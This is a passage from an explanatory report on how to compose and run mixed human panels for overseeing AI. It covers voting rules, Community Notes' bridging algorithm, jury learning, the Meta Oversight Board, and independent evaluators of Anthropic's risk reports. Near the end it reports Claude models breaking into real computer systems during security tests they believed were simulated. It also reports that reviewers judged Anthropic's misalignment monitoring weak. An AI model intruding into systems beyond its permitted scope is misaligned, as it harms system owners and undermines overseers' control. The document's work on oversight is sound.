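Groups with equal numbers on each side can reach a deadlock. Three judges deciding by majority avoid this when the question is yes or no. The US Federal Election Commission, by contrast, has six seats, no more than three of them for one party, and needs four votes to act. Suppose an AI board follows the same design and considers a biased answer that each member of one camp would flag 90% of the time and each member of the other 20% of the time. If the members vote independently, they will tie on about 47% of such answers and block only 38%. A tie is not neutral in practice. If the model stays in use until four members object, every tie counts as approval. (Other voting rules come later.)

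Members who want to avoid deadlock may trade votes. One might care most about self-harm advice and another about political slant, and each could support the other on the issue that matters most to them. Both would then vote against their judgement in one case, and nobody outside would know. Cross and Tiller doubted that such trading could explain their results, because a judge who didn't care about a case would gain more by doing a favour for a colleague than for an agency. Sunstein and colleagues describe a milder bargain, in which a lone judge supports the result in exchange for a more cautious opinion. This can be useful, since a narrow ruling does less damage if it is wrong, but the record will show three judges in agreement.

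A lone member who disagrees may also keep quiet. In Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's data, Republican appointees sitting with two Democrats dissented in only about 3% of cases, or about 8% if Trump had appointed them. Many of the other cases were probably easy, so some of this agreement was probably sincere. But Sunstein and colleagues suspect that judges often sign an opinion they doubt because a dissent takes effort and changes nothing. Although Trump's appointees dissented more often, their panels' decisions were no more conservative.

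Wikipedia editors who tried alone to correct the slant of an article controlled by a like-minded group were often banned. A single ally can help a lot. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one of the actors gave the right answer instead, the rate fell by about three quarters. An organiser with six seats to fill might therefore do better to give two of them to people who share a minority view, as Sommers did, than to recruit six people with six different outlooks.

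Finally, people may discount a dissenter they know to be partisan. When a judge dissents, the full appeals court can decide to rehear the case, which it does in only about 1% of cases. *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2015) studied when dissents led to a rehearing between 1986 and 2002. The chance of a rehearing was 3% when the dissenter was ideologically far from the majority and 17% when the dissenter was close to it.

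The full court's reaction makes sense, because a partisan will object to small errors as well as serious ones. Suppose an AI board makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are seriously wrong. A member who usually agrees with the majority objects to 50 of those 100 and to 18 of the other decisions, so 74% of her objections are worth acting on. A committed opponent objects to 90 of the 100 and to 360 of the others, so only 20% of his objections are worth acting on. A supervisor who can review 450 objections would catch 90 serious errors with the opponent on the board, compared with 50 with the first member. A supervisor who can review only 68 would catch 50 from the first member's objections, but only about 14 from a random sample of the opponent's.

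## How a panel's separate judgements are combined

Most raters never meet, so someone has to combine their separate votes into one verdict. Using a majority vote, for example, can undo most of the benefit of choosing a diverse panel.

### The same six raters under different rules

In a hypothetical example, six raters each separately judge 1,100 outputs, 100 of which are failures. Raters can come from group A or group B. Both groups can recognise 80 of the failures, but only group B can recognise the other 20. Each rater has a 50% chance of flagging a failure they can recognise and a 5% chance of flagging any other output, including failures they can't recognise.

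If one flag is enough to block an output, a failure gets through only when all six raters pass it. The expected numbers of failures caught are:

Six raters from A: 80 × (1 − 0.5⁶) + 20 × (1 − 0.95⁶) ≈ 84

Three from each group: 80 × (1 − 0.5⁶) + 20 × (1 − 0.5³ × 0.95³) ≈ 97

The mixed panel catches about 13 more failures. (Six raters from group B would catch 98, because in this example they can recognise everything, but real groups probably each have blind spots.) Either panel also flags about 265 of the 1,000 acceptable outputs (1 − 0.95⁶), so nearly three quarters of the outputs the mixed panel flags are acceptable. This rule suits a first search for failures, when somebody will check the flags before acting on them.

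Under a majority rule that requires at least four flags, the false alarms almost disappear, but so does the benefit of mixing. Let a and b be the numbers of flags from the two groups. For a failure that only group B can recognise, the probability of four or more flags is

P(b = 3) × P(a ≥ 1) + P(b = 2) × P(a ≥ 2) + P(b = 1) × P(a = 3) ≈ 0.021.

The mixed panel catches about 0.4 of these 20 failures. Even if all three B raters flag one, a member of group A must also flag it by luck. The panel does better on the other 80 but still catches only 34% of them, because each rater notices a failure half the time and four of the six must flag it.

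Another rule blocks an output if at least two of the three raters in either group flag it. Two or more raters in a group will flag a failure they can recognise half the time, and anything else 0.725% of the time. The mixed panel then catches

80 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) + 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.99275) ≈ 70

failures, with 1 − 0.99275² ≈ 1.4% false alarms.

A bridging rule accepts a verdict only when people who usually disagree both support it. If majorities of both groups must flag an output before anyone blocks it, the panel catches

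80 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.00725 ≈ 20

failures, and almost none of the 20 that only group B can recognise.

| What it takes to block an output | Caught by six from A | Caught by three from each | Of the 20 only B can recognise (mixed panel) | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag | 84 | 97 | 18 | 265 |
| Any two flags | 72 | 82 | 11 | 33 |
| Two of three in either group | 60 | 70 | 10 | 14 |
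| Any four flags | 27.5 | 27.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Two of three in both groups | 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(For the all-A panel, the last column is the same, and the "groups" are just two sets of three.)

Requiring two flags from the same group catches nearly as many of the 20 as accepting any two flags, with less than half the false alarms, because accidental flags can come from any two of the six raters and only six of the 15 possible pairs are in the same group. But the organiser has to know which groups matter. If she sorts people by party when the relevant difference is religion, two B raters might end up in one group and the third in the other, and the panel would catch about six of the 20 instead of ten.

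The bridging rule does badly at finding failures because it requires both groups to support the flag. An organiser could instead require both groups to support the release. Either group's majority could then block an output, which is the rule that catches 70. Before adopting a bridging rule, a board needs to decide what happens when the groups disagree. Disagreement should probably stop a release if a missed failure could injure someone, but it is a reason to hold back a public warning that both sides need to trust.

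The example assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and its differences between groups are larger than most of those found in real ratings.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a bridging rule on a very large scale. In its Community Notes programme, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large group of like-minded people could get its favourite notes shown. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

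rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes μ as the general mood, i_u as how friendly the rater is to notes in general, and i_n as the note's helpfulness. The last two terms, f_u and f_n, are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The program infers these positions from which raters rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or the right.

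The program finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so the program attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose raters sit at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, and a typical note gets a rating of 0.4, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. If both sides rate a note 1, viewpoint can't explain the extra 0.6, so all of it counts as helpfulness. If one side rates the note 1 and the other 0, a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5 reproduce the ratings exactly.

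If only one side has rated the note, and everyone on that side liked it, any split of the 0.6 between helpfulness and viewpoint would fit the ratings, but 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for viewpoint carries the smallest penalty. Praise from one side therefore counts no more towards helpfulness than a divided verdict does. X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and it passes some further checks, and labels it unhelpful if the score is −0.08 or below. Notes that score in between need more ratings.

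The penalty also pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero until enough people have rated it. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The note that both sides liked would need 18 ratings to qualify, because 0.6 × 18 ÷ (18 + 9) = 0.40.

### What Community Notes gets right and what it misses

In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, those who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old supermajority rule made users 22% less likely to agree. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose between the methods, which probably inflated the result for the one they chose. In their next survey, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes with lower scores.

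The clearest gain was that both parties found the bridged notes more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, Republicans by about ten percentage points and Democrats by about three.

The notes that X shows also seem to be accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at X, cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). They also cite studies in which a note cut the spread of a misleading post by about half.

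X fails to show many good notes, partly by design. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones, because bad ones would damage the programme's reputation. According to Laprevotte, X shows about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Many of the rest may deserve to stay hidden, so that figure doesn't measure how many good notes X misses. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is a better guide. It found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear, according to a summary in *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages.

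*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, reports that accurate notes are less likely to appear the more polarising their subject is. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) therefore warns that the rule can suppress sound fact-checks on political claims. The 20 failures that only group B recognises present the same problem. A correct note is unlikely to appear if one party's supporters won't accept that the claim is false.

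Even agreement between the two sides may not last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30% of the notes that X displayed disappeared later, and that notes on health and politics disappeared more often.

Good notes can stay hidden because they get too few ratings, as well as because raters disagree. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met all the main requirements except the helpfulness score. About a third had good enough ratings on average but needed more of them. Many will never get them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings after their first day. Notes on claims that are hard to check are the most affected. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that they get fewer "helpful" ratings but not significantly fewer "not helpful" ones, so raters seem to skip them rather than object to them.

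Laprevotte proposes showing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes X has already shown. The strength of the evidence is judged by how many people on each side support or oppose the note. Tested on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have shown 35,945 that X did not. An independent sample of raters graded these about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had selected. A bridging rule can therefore miss fewer good notes while still relying on agreement between the two sides.

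AI has added to the shortage of ratings. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 the largest of them wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Human raters still decide which notes appear. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between late 2025 and early 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed. An AI developer that automates its red team could likewise find far more suspected failures than its panel has time to judge.

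A single scale of viewpoints also leaves out some disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second scale, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But with only one scale, the program records notes that divide people on the second scale as having weak appeal, and does not record that people at one end of it support them.

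Meta, which adopted X's method in 2025, has had less success with it. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that 1.4 million contributors in the United States had produced just over 50,000 published notes in a year and a half. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

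A bridging rule also gives each side a veto. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes hidden. If an adversarial panel required both the developer's representatives and its critics to support every flag, the representatives could protect the model without any conspiracy, just by voting no.

### Choosing whose votes count

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person in charge choose the voters. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The model predicts how each of the 17,280 raters would score a comment none of them had seen, rather than predicting the average score.

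The user fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It also shows how individual jurors would probably vote, so the user can see who would object.

The predictions missed individual raters' actual scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every rater. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 volunteer moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original data, and the juries changed 14% of the verdicts. No outside standard existed for judging whether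 the new verdicts were better.

Choosing the jurors does not remove the problem with majorities. In the six-rater example with the four-flag rule, giving group B four of the six seats raises the number of its 20 special failures caught from 0.4 to about 2, and giving it all six seats raises the number to only about 7. Averaging scores, as jury learning does, can also let the other jurors' scores outweigh a lone objector's.

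Gordon and colleagues offer two refinements, one of which is the conditional jury, whose make-up changes with the subject. For example, women might fill half the seats when a comment is about women. This suits insults aimed at an obvious target, but a person or program must first identify the target.

A counterfactual jury is the jury that reverses the verdict with the fewest changes in membership. For example, suppose members of group A would score a comment 0.5, members of group B would score it 2.25, and the jury calls it toxic if the average is above 1. With nine A jurors and three B jurors, the average is 0.94. With eight and four, it is 1.08. Replacing one A juror with a B juror reverses the verdict, so the user can see that the decision depends on whom they seated.

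Jury learning is most useful for deciding openly whose standard to apply. It is less suited to discovering new kinds of failure because it predicts each person's vote from their scores on earlier comments.

### A minority's right to a second review

A panel could also let one or two dissenting members send an output for a second review without letting them block it. The US Supreme Court similarly lets four of its nine justices agree to hear a case, although deciding it requires five.

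In the six-rater example, if any single flag triggers a review, the mixed panel sends 97 failures and 265 acceptable outputs to second reviewers. If those reviewers read the objector's reasons and reach the right answer nine times in ten, they will block 87 failures and about 27 acceptable outputs. That is more failures and fewer acceptable outputs than the panel would block by rejecting everything with two flags. This adds 362 reviews to the original 6,600 ratings, and each review takes longer than a rating. If that is too many reviews, the organiser could require two flags from the same group before a review. Then only about 85 outputs need a second review, and the panel blocks 63 failures and one or two acceptable outputs.

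The outcome of a second review depends on who the reviewers are and whether they see the reasons for an objection. If they all come from group A and never see the reasons, they will probably confirm only one of the 18 failures that group B alone recognised and sent on. Reading the explanations, as STAR's arbitrators did, makes reviewers more likely to uphold an unusual objection. A second review can also settle a tie when the panel is evenly divided. A committed opponent could still overwhelm the reviewers with objections, so the organiser may need to limit how many each member can make.

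### More raters or more outputs

With a fixed budget, having more people rate each output means rating fewer outputs. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated ratings based on five real datasets and created two imaginary AI models, one that answered as people do and one that was slightly worse. They asked how many ratings it would take to tell the models apart reliably, and how best to divide those ratings among items.

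The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. On DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, comparing each model's majority verdicts with people's required about 1,000 ratings, and one rater per conversation worked best. Comparing the full range of answers, which also captures how many people disagreed, required only 500 ratings, with 80 raters for each of about six conversations. In most of the datasets, measures of the full range worked best with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters are often too few to capture human disagreement, but that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters.

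That budget may be too low, because the simulation treated every rating as coming from a separate person, whereas in practice one harsh rater affects every item they judge. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by using a dataset in which the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, and found that comparing majority verdicts then required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Neither study tested its advice by collecting new ratings.

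These simulations also measure how reliably one can compare two models, which is different from finding failures. In the six-rater example, the 6,600 ratings could instead cover 3,300 outputs, including 300 failures, with one rater from each group judging each output. If one flag is enough, the pair will flag about 212 failures, more than twice as many as the panel of six. But the pair will miss 29% of the failures it judges, compared with 3% for the panel of six.

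Assigning only a few raters to each output makes sense when a developer is sampling a model's answers to learn how it fails. If the panel has to approve every output before the public sees it, each output needs more raters. The developer also can't tell from two raters whether an objection is personal or shared by a whole group, so it might send the outputs they flag to ten or more people from each group.

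## What happened when mixed boards were set up

A board can catch a failure only if it sees the evidence, and catching it helps only if somebody then acts. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett's guide for AI developers, treats membership as one design choice alongside the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision rules and resources. The boards that companies and governments have tried differ in all these ways, so their records can't isolate the effect of mixed membership. They do give some idea of how much mixed membership matters compared with access to evidence and power to act.

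### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose the eight members, who included several academics, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was due to meet four times that year and could only give advice.

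Within days, more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her views on transgender rights and immigration. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council. Google dissolved it on 4 April, before it met.

The council never examined a product, so we can't learn from it whether a mixed board catches more problems. But it shows that a member chosen for balance can reduce trust in a board. There was a case for including a conservative, since Americans of both parties later saw a left-wing slant in most chatbots' political answers. The employees objected that James opposed protections for some of the people whom biased AI was most likely to harm. Google had picked the members itself, so neither side could appeal to a selection procedure that both accepted.

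### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer, hearing appeals since October 2020 about posts that Facebook and Instagram removed or left up. Meta, then called Facebook, chose four co-chairs, including a conservative former US judge and a former prime minister of Denmark. Meta and the co-chairs then chose the other initial members together. Just Security notes that Meta is the only funder of the trust that pays for the board. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

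The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook refused to answer seven of the 46 questions the board sent it while considering the case. The board found that Trump had used the authority of the presidency to support the attackers, but it objected to a penalty with no time limit or clear standard. Tech Policy Press reported that the board gave Facebook six months to reach a proper decision. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

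Facebook gave the board a misleading answer when asked whether Trump's account got special treatment. It said that cross-check, a system that gave some users' posts extra review before removal, affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* used leaked documents to show that cross-check covered millions of users. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and investigated.

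In its December 2022 opinion, the board recommended that Meta measure how the system performed and say more about who was on the list. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, whose article the Berkman Klein Center (2022) excerpted, thought the opinion showed the board's potential for reform better than the Trump ruling did.

The politically mixed board asked about the right subject but still missed the problem, which came to light because an employee leaked documents. Once the leak gave it a clue, the board made detailed and useful recommendations. Similarly, in Block's experiments, opponents who had no clue to the damaging fact tended not to uncover it.

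The board has also led Meta to find its own mistakes. According to the board's annual report for 2021, Meta re-examined about 130 cases that the board had shortlisted and decided it had been wrong in 51 of them. In one case, Instagram had removed a post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK. After the board selected the case, Facebook discovered that three years earlier it had lost track of a rule allowing such posts. Meta found these errors before the board's members had ruled on the cases, so their differing politics probably contributed little.

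The board decided 20 cases that year, out of more than a million appeals, which is far too few to estimate what share of Meta's mistakes it misses. It also can't stop Meta from changing the rules. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but they stayed in force.

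Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, is sceptical about legitimacy but finds that the board became meaningfully independent of Meta and brought about real reforms. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, credits the board with making Meta more transparent and influencing its policies.

Some of the board's members, including Suzanne Nossel, now want AI developers to accept similar oversight. Nossel's article *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Just Security, 2026) draws on the board's experience to discuss what effective oversight of AI would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Meta similarly agreed to be bound by the board's decisions on individual posts, but not on policy.

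Nossel's colleagues on the board, writing in Tech Policy Press, recommend funding that the company can't take back, fixed terms for members, and published decisions with reasons. They also cite Nossel's objection that Anthropic's "constitution", the principles it wrote for its model Claude, has no enforcement mechanism and recognises no rights for users. In an open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), the Oversight Board argues for outside oversight. The board could benefit, because developers who agree might hire it.

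Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has considerable power on paper, since directors it appointed hold a majority on the company's board. But Nossel's colleagues complain that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders don't understand. The trust may also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

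### Seats for countries and for people affected

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has forty expert members. Its job is to summarise existing research in annual reports, with shorter briefs in between. It has no power to demand a developer's records, so it will usually learn of a failure only after someone else has published it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the panel's origins. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more influence over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its forty experts have their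 main jobs at big US technology firms. The other 36 can outvote these four, but may know less about the newest models and find it hard to tell when the four are leaving something out.

Oweke's main concern is the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. On the UN's climate panel, governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, which makes them more likely to accept the findings. But a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel works faster and involves governments less, so it may be more independent but easier for governments to ignore.

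A different proposal would give seats to people affected by AI decisions, such as applicants for housing vouchers or defendants seeking bail. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), Anna Lenhart recommends that US agencies recruit and train such people to help with buying AI systems and writing standards. She models the program on the Food and Drug Administration, which has involved patients in overseeing drug development since AIDS activists demanded a role. Patients can influence how a trial measures success and how much risk is acceptable.

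This would fill the gap that opposed experts can leave when neither side gains by mentioning a third person. A tenant might know, for example, that landlords in her city often file for eviction and then drop the case, so a program that counts filings will treat reliable tenants as bad risks. But she needs access to the program's design to know that it counts filings. Lenhart warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show and gives them no influence over the result.

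### Party balance required by law

Several US agencies cannot draw all their members from one party. The clearest case is the Federal Election Commission, where neither party can hold a majority. Congress designed it that way after the Watergate scandal so that neither party could use it against the other.

The commissioners deadlocked on about 3% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and about 30% in those closed in 2016, according to a count by Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who left in 2017. Ravel favoured stricter enforcement, and Republican commissioners would say many of these complaints deserved to fail. Even so, the increase shows how much the same rule's effect can change as the parties move apart. The ties protect people from unfounded charges but also let some real violations go unaddressed.

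From 2021, Democratic commissioners sometimes refused to close a case after a tied vote, so that the person who had complained could ask a court to step in. This works much like sending a tied case to a second review.

A politically balanced board can lose its ability to act, or its balance, when seats are left empty. The Federal Election Commission had too few members to act for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, and again from May 2025. At the Federal Trade Commission, no more than three of the five members may come from one party, but the rule doesn't require the other two seats to be filled. President Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, leaving only Republicans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Supreme Court's decision in the resulting case, *Slaughter*, further limits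 the independence of federal agencies. A party-balanced federal AI board might therefore stay balanced only as long as the president wanted it to.

A president can also try to satisfy such a rule by appointing a sympathetic member of the other party. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel studied appointments to 23 agencies in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using campaign donations to estimate appointees' politics. They found that this has become harder as the parties have sorted by ideology, so the rules now produce members whose politics differ. It is harder to establish whether balance changes an agency's decisions, because Congress did not assign the rule to agencies at random. Panels of judges offer a better test, and a colleague from the other party moderates their results in many kinds of case.

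### What specialists found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has no party balance and no seats for the public. Its reviewers are specialists with broadly similar training, so they are closer to a uniform panel. They have reviewed several of Anthropic's reports estimating the risk of catastrophe from its models.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Finding the miscounted answer took access to the details and some skill with surveys,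 and a wider range of political views seems unlikely to have helped.

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

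The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The review also covered only part of the report, so the reviewers couldn't be expected to catch failures in the rest. In another part, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the report.

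In November, METR published two further reviews, based on much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe roughly what was missing, but the public could check less of the reviewers' reasoning.

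As with Facebook's lost rule, preparing evidence for an outsider, in this case METR, exposed a mistake at Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their earlier search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

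### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

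Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consultancy that partners with it to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has something to lose from a harsh report. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

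Leading developers also signed a White House accord on 29 September, agreeing to use independent auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence or specify what qualifications auditors or evaluators need. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

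The deeper conflict of interest is that a developer can choose and pay its own assessor. An article on the Council on Foreign Relations website compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that developers pay into a common fund and that a neutral clearinghouse assign the auditors.

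Experimental evidence for this arrangement comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much the repeat measurements contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk that a model will deceive its developer.

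AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer could lose its own money if it overlooks a danger, so it has reason to challenge a developer that wants a low premium. But it has less reason to look for harms that nobody can sue over, such as political slant, or for catastrophes that would bankrupt it whatever the premium.

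These proposals include mixed membership mainly to guard against industry control. At FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually neglects the public's priorities. An AI board would have to recheck its members' interests regularly after appointing them.

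Better rules on independence would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no standard to audit against because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that outsiders don't have to trust an assessor's private judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead stresses that auditors need to see far more non-public information than they do now.

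An independent, well-informed assessor can also be given too narrow a task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that badly designed assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most. A mixed board could help here by deciding what the specialists should look for, even if its members never test a model.

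### Legitimacy and detection

One reading of this record is that mixed boards are better at making decisions acceptable than at catching failures. The discoveries came from a leaker, specialists with access, and companies preparing for an outsider's questions. Balanced membership served other purposes, such as reassuring each party that the other could not use the election commission against it. On this view, a developer that can afford only one panel should fill it with specialists.

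The usual reply is that a finding is useless if nobody trusts it enough to act on it. Suppose a model has 50 serious failures. Specialists find 40 of them, but the officials who could order changes suspect the specialists of bias and act on only half, so 20 get fixed. A mixed board finds only 30, but the officials act on 80% of its findings, so 24 get fixed. If the law required the developer to fix every confirmed failure, the specialists' findings would lead to 40 fixes and the mixed board's to 30. Trust matters most where action is voluntary, as it is for most AI developers now.

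How much trust an assessor needs also depends on what it concludes. METR's ties to Anthropic make its agreement that the risk was low less persuasive to someone like Gyges, but they make its criticisms more persuasive. Similarly, a dissent carries more weight with an appeals court when it comes from a judge who is close to the majority. A mixed board would add most to a verdict that a model is safe, because people have most reason to doubt that verdict when it comes from assessors with ties to the developer.

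Mixed membership does not guarantee trust, as Google found, and unearned trust can do harm. If a respected board approves a model after seeing only what the developer chose to show, journalists and officials may stop examining the model themselves. Before anyone relies on its approval, the board should publish which records it asked for and which the developer refused to hand over.

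## AI stand-ins, AI debate and failures that humans cannot see

Human panels are slow and expensive, and a popular chatbot writes more in a minute than a panel could read in a year. AI systems already make some of the comparisons between answers that developers use to train models. If a model could also predict how a believer, an atheist or a Republican would judge an answer, a developer could simulate a mixed panel at almost no cost.

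### Asking a model to answer as someone else

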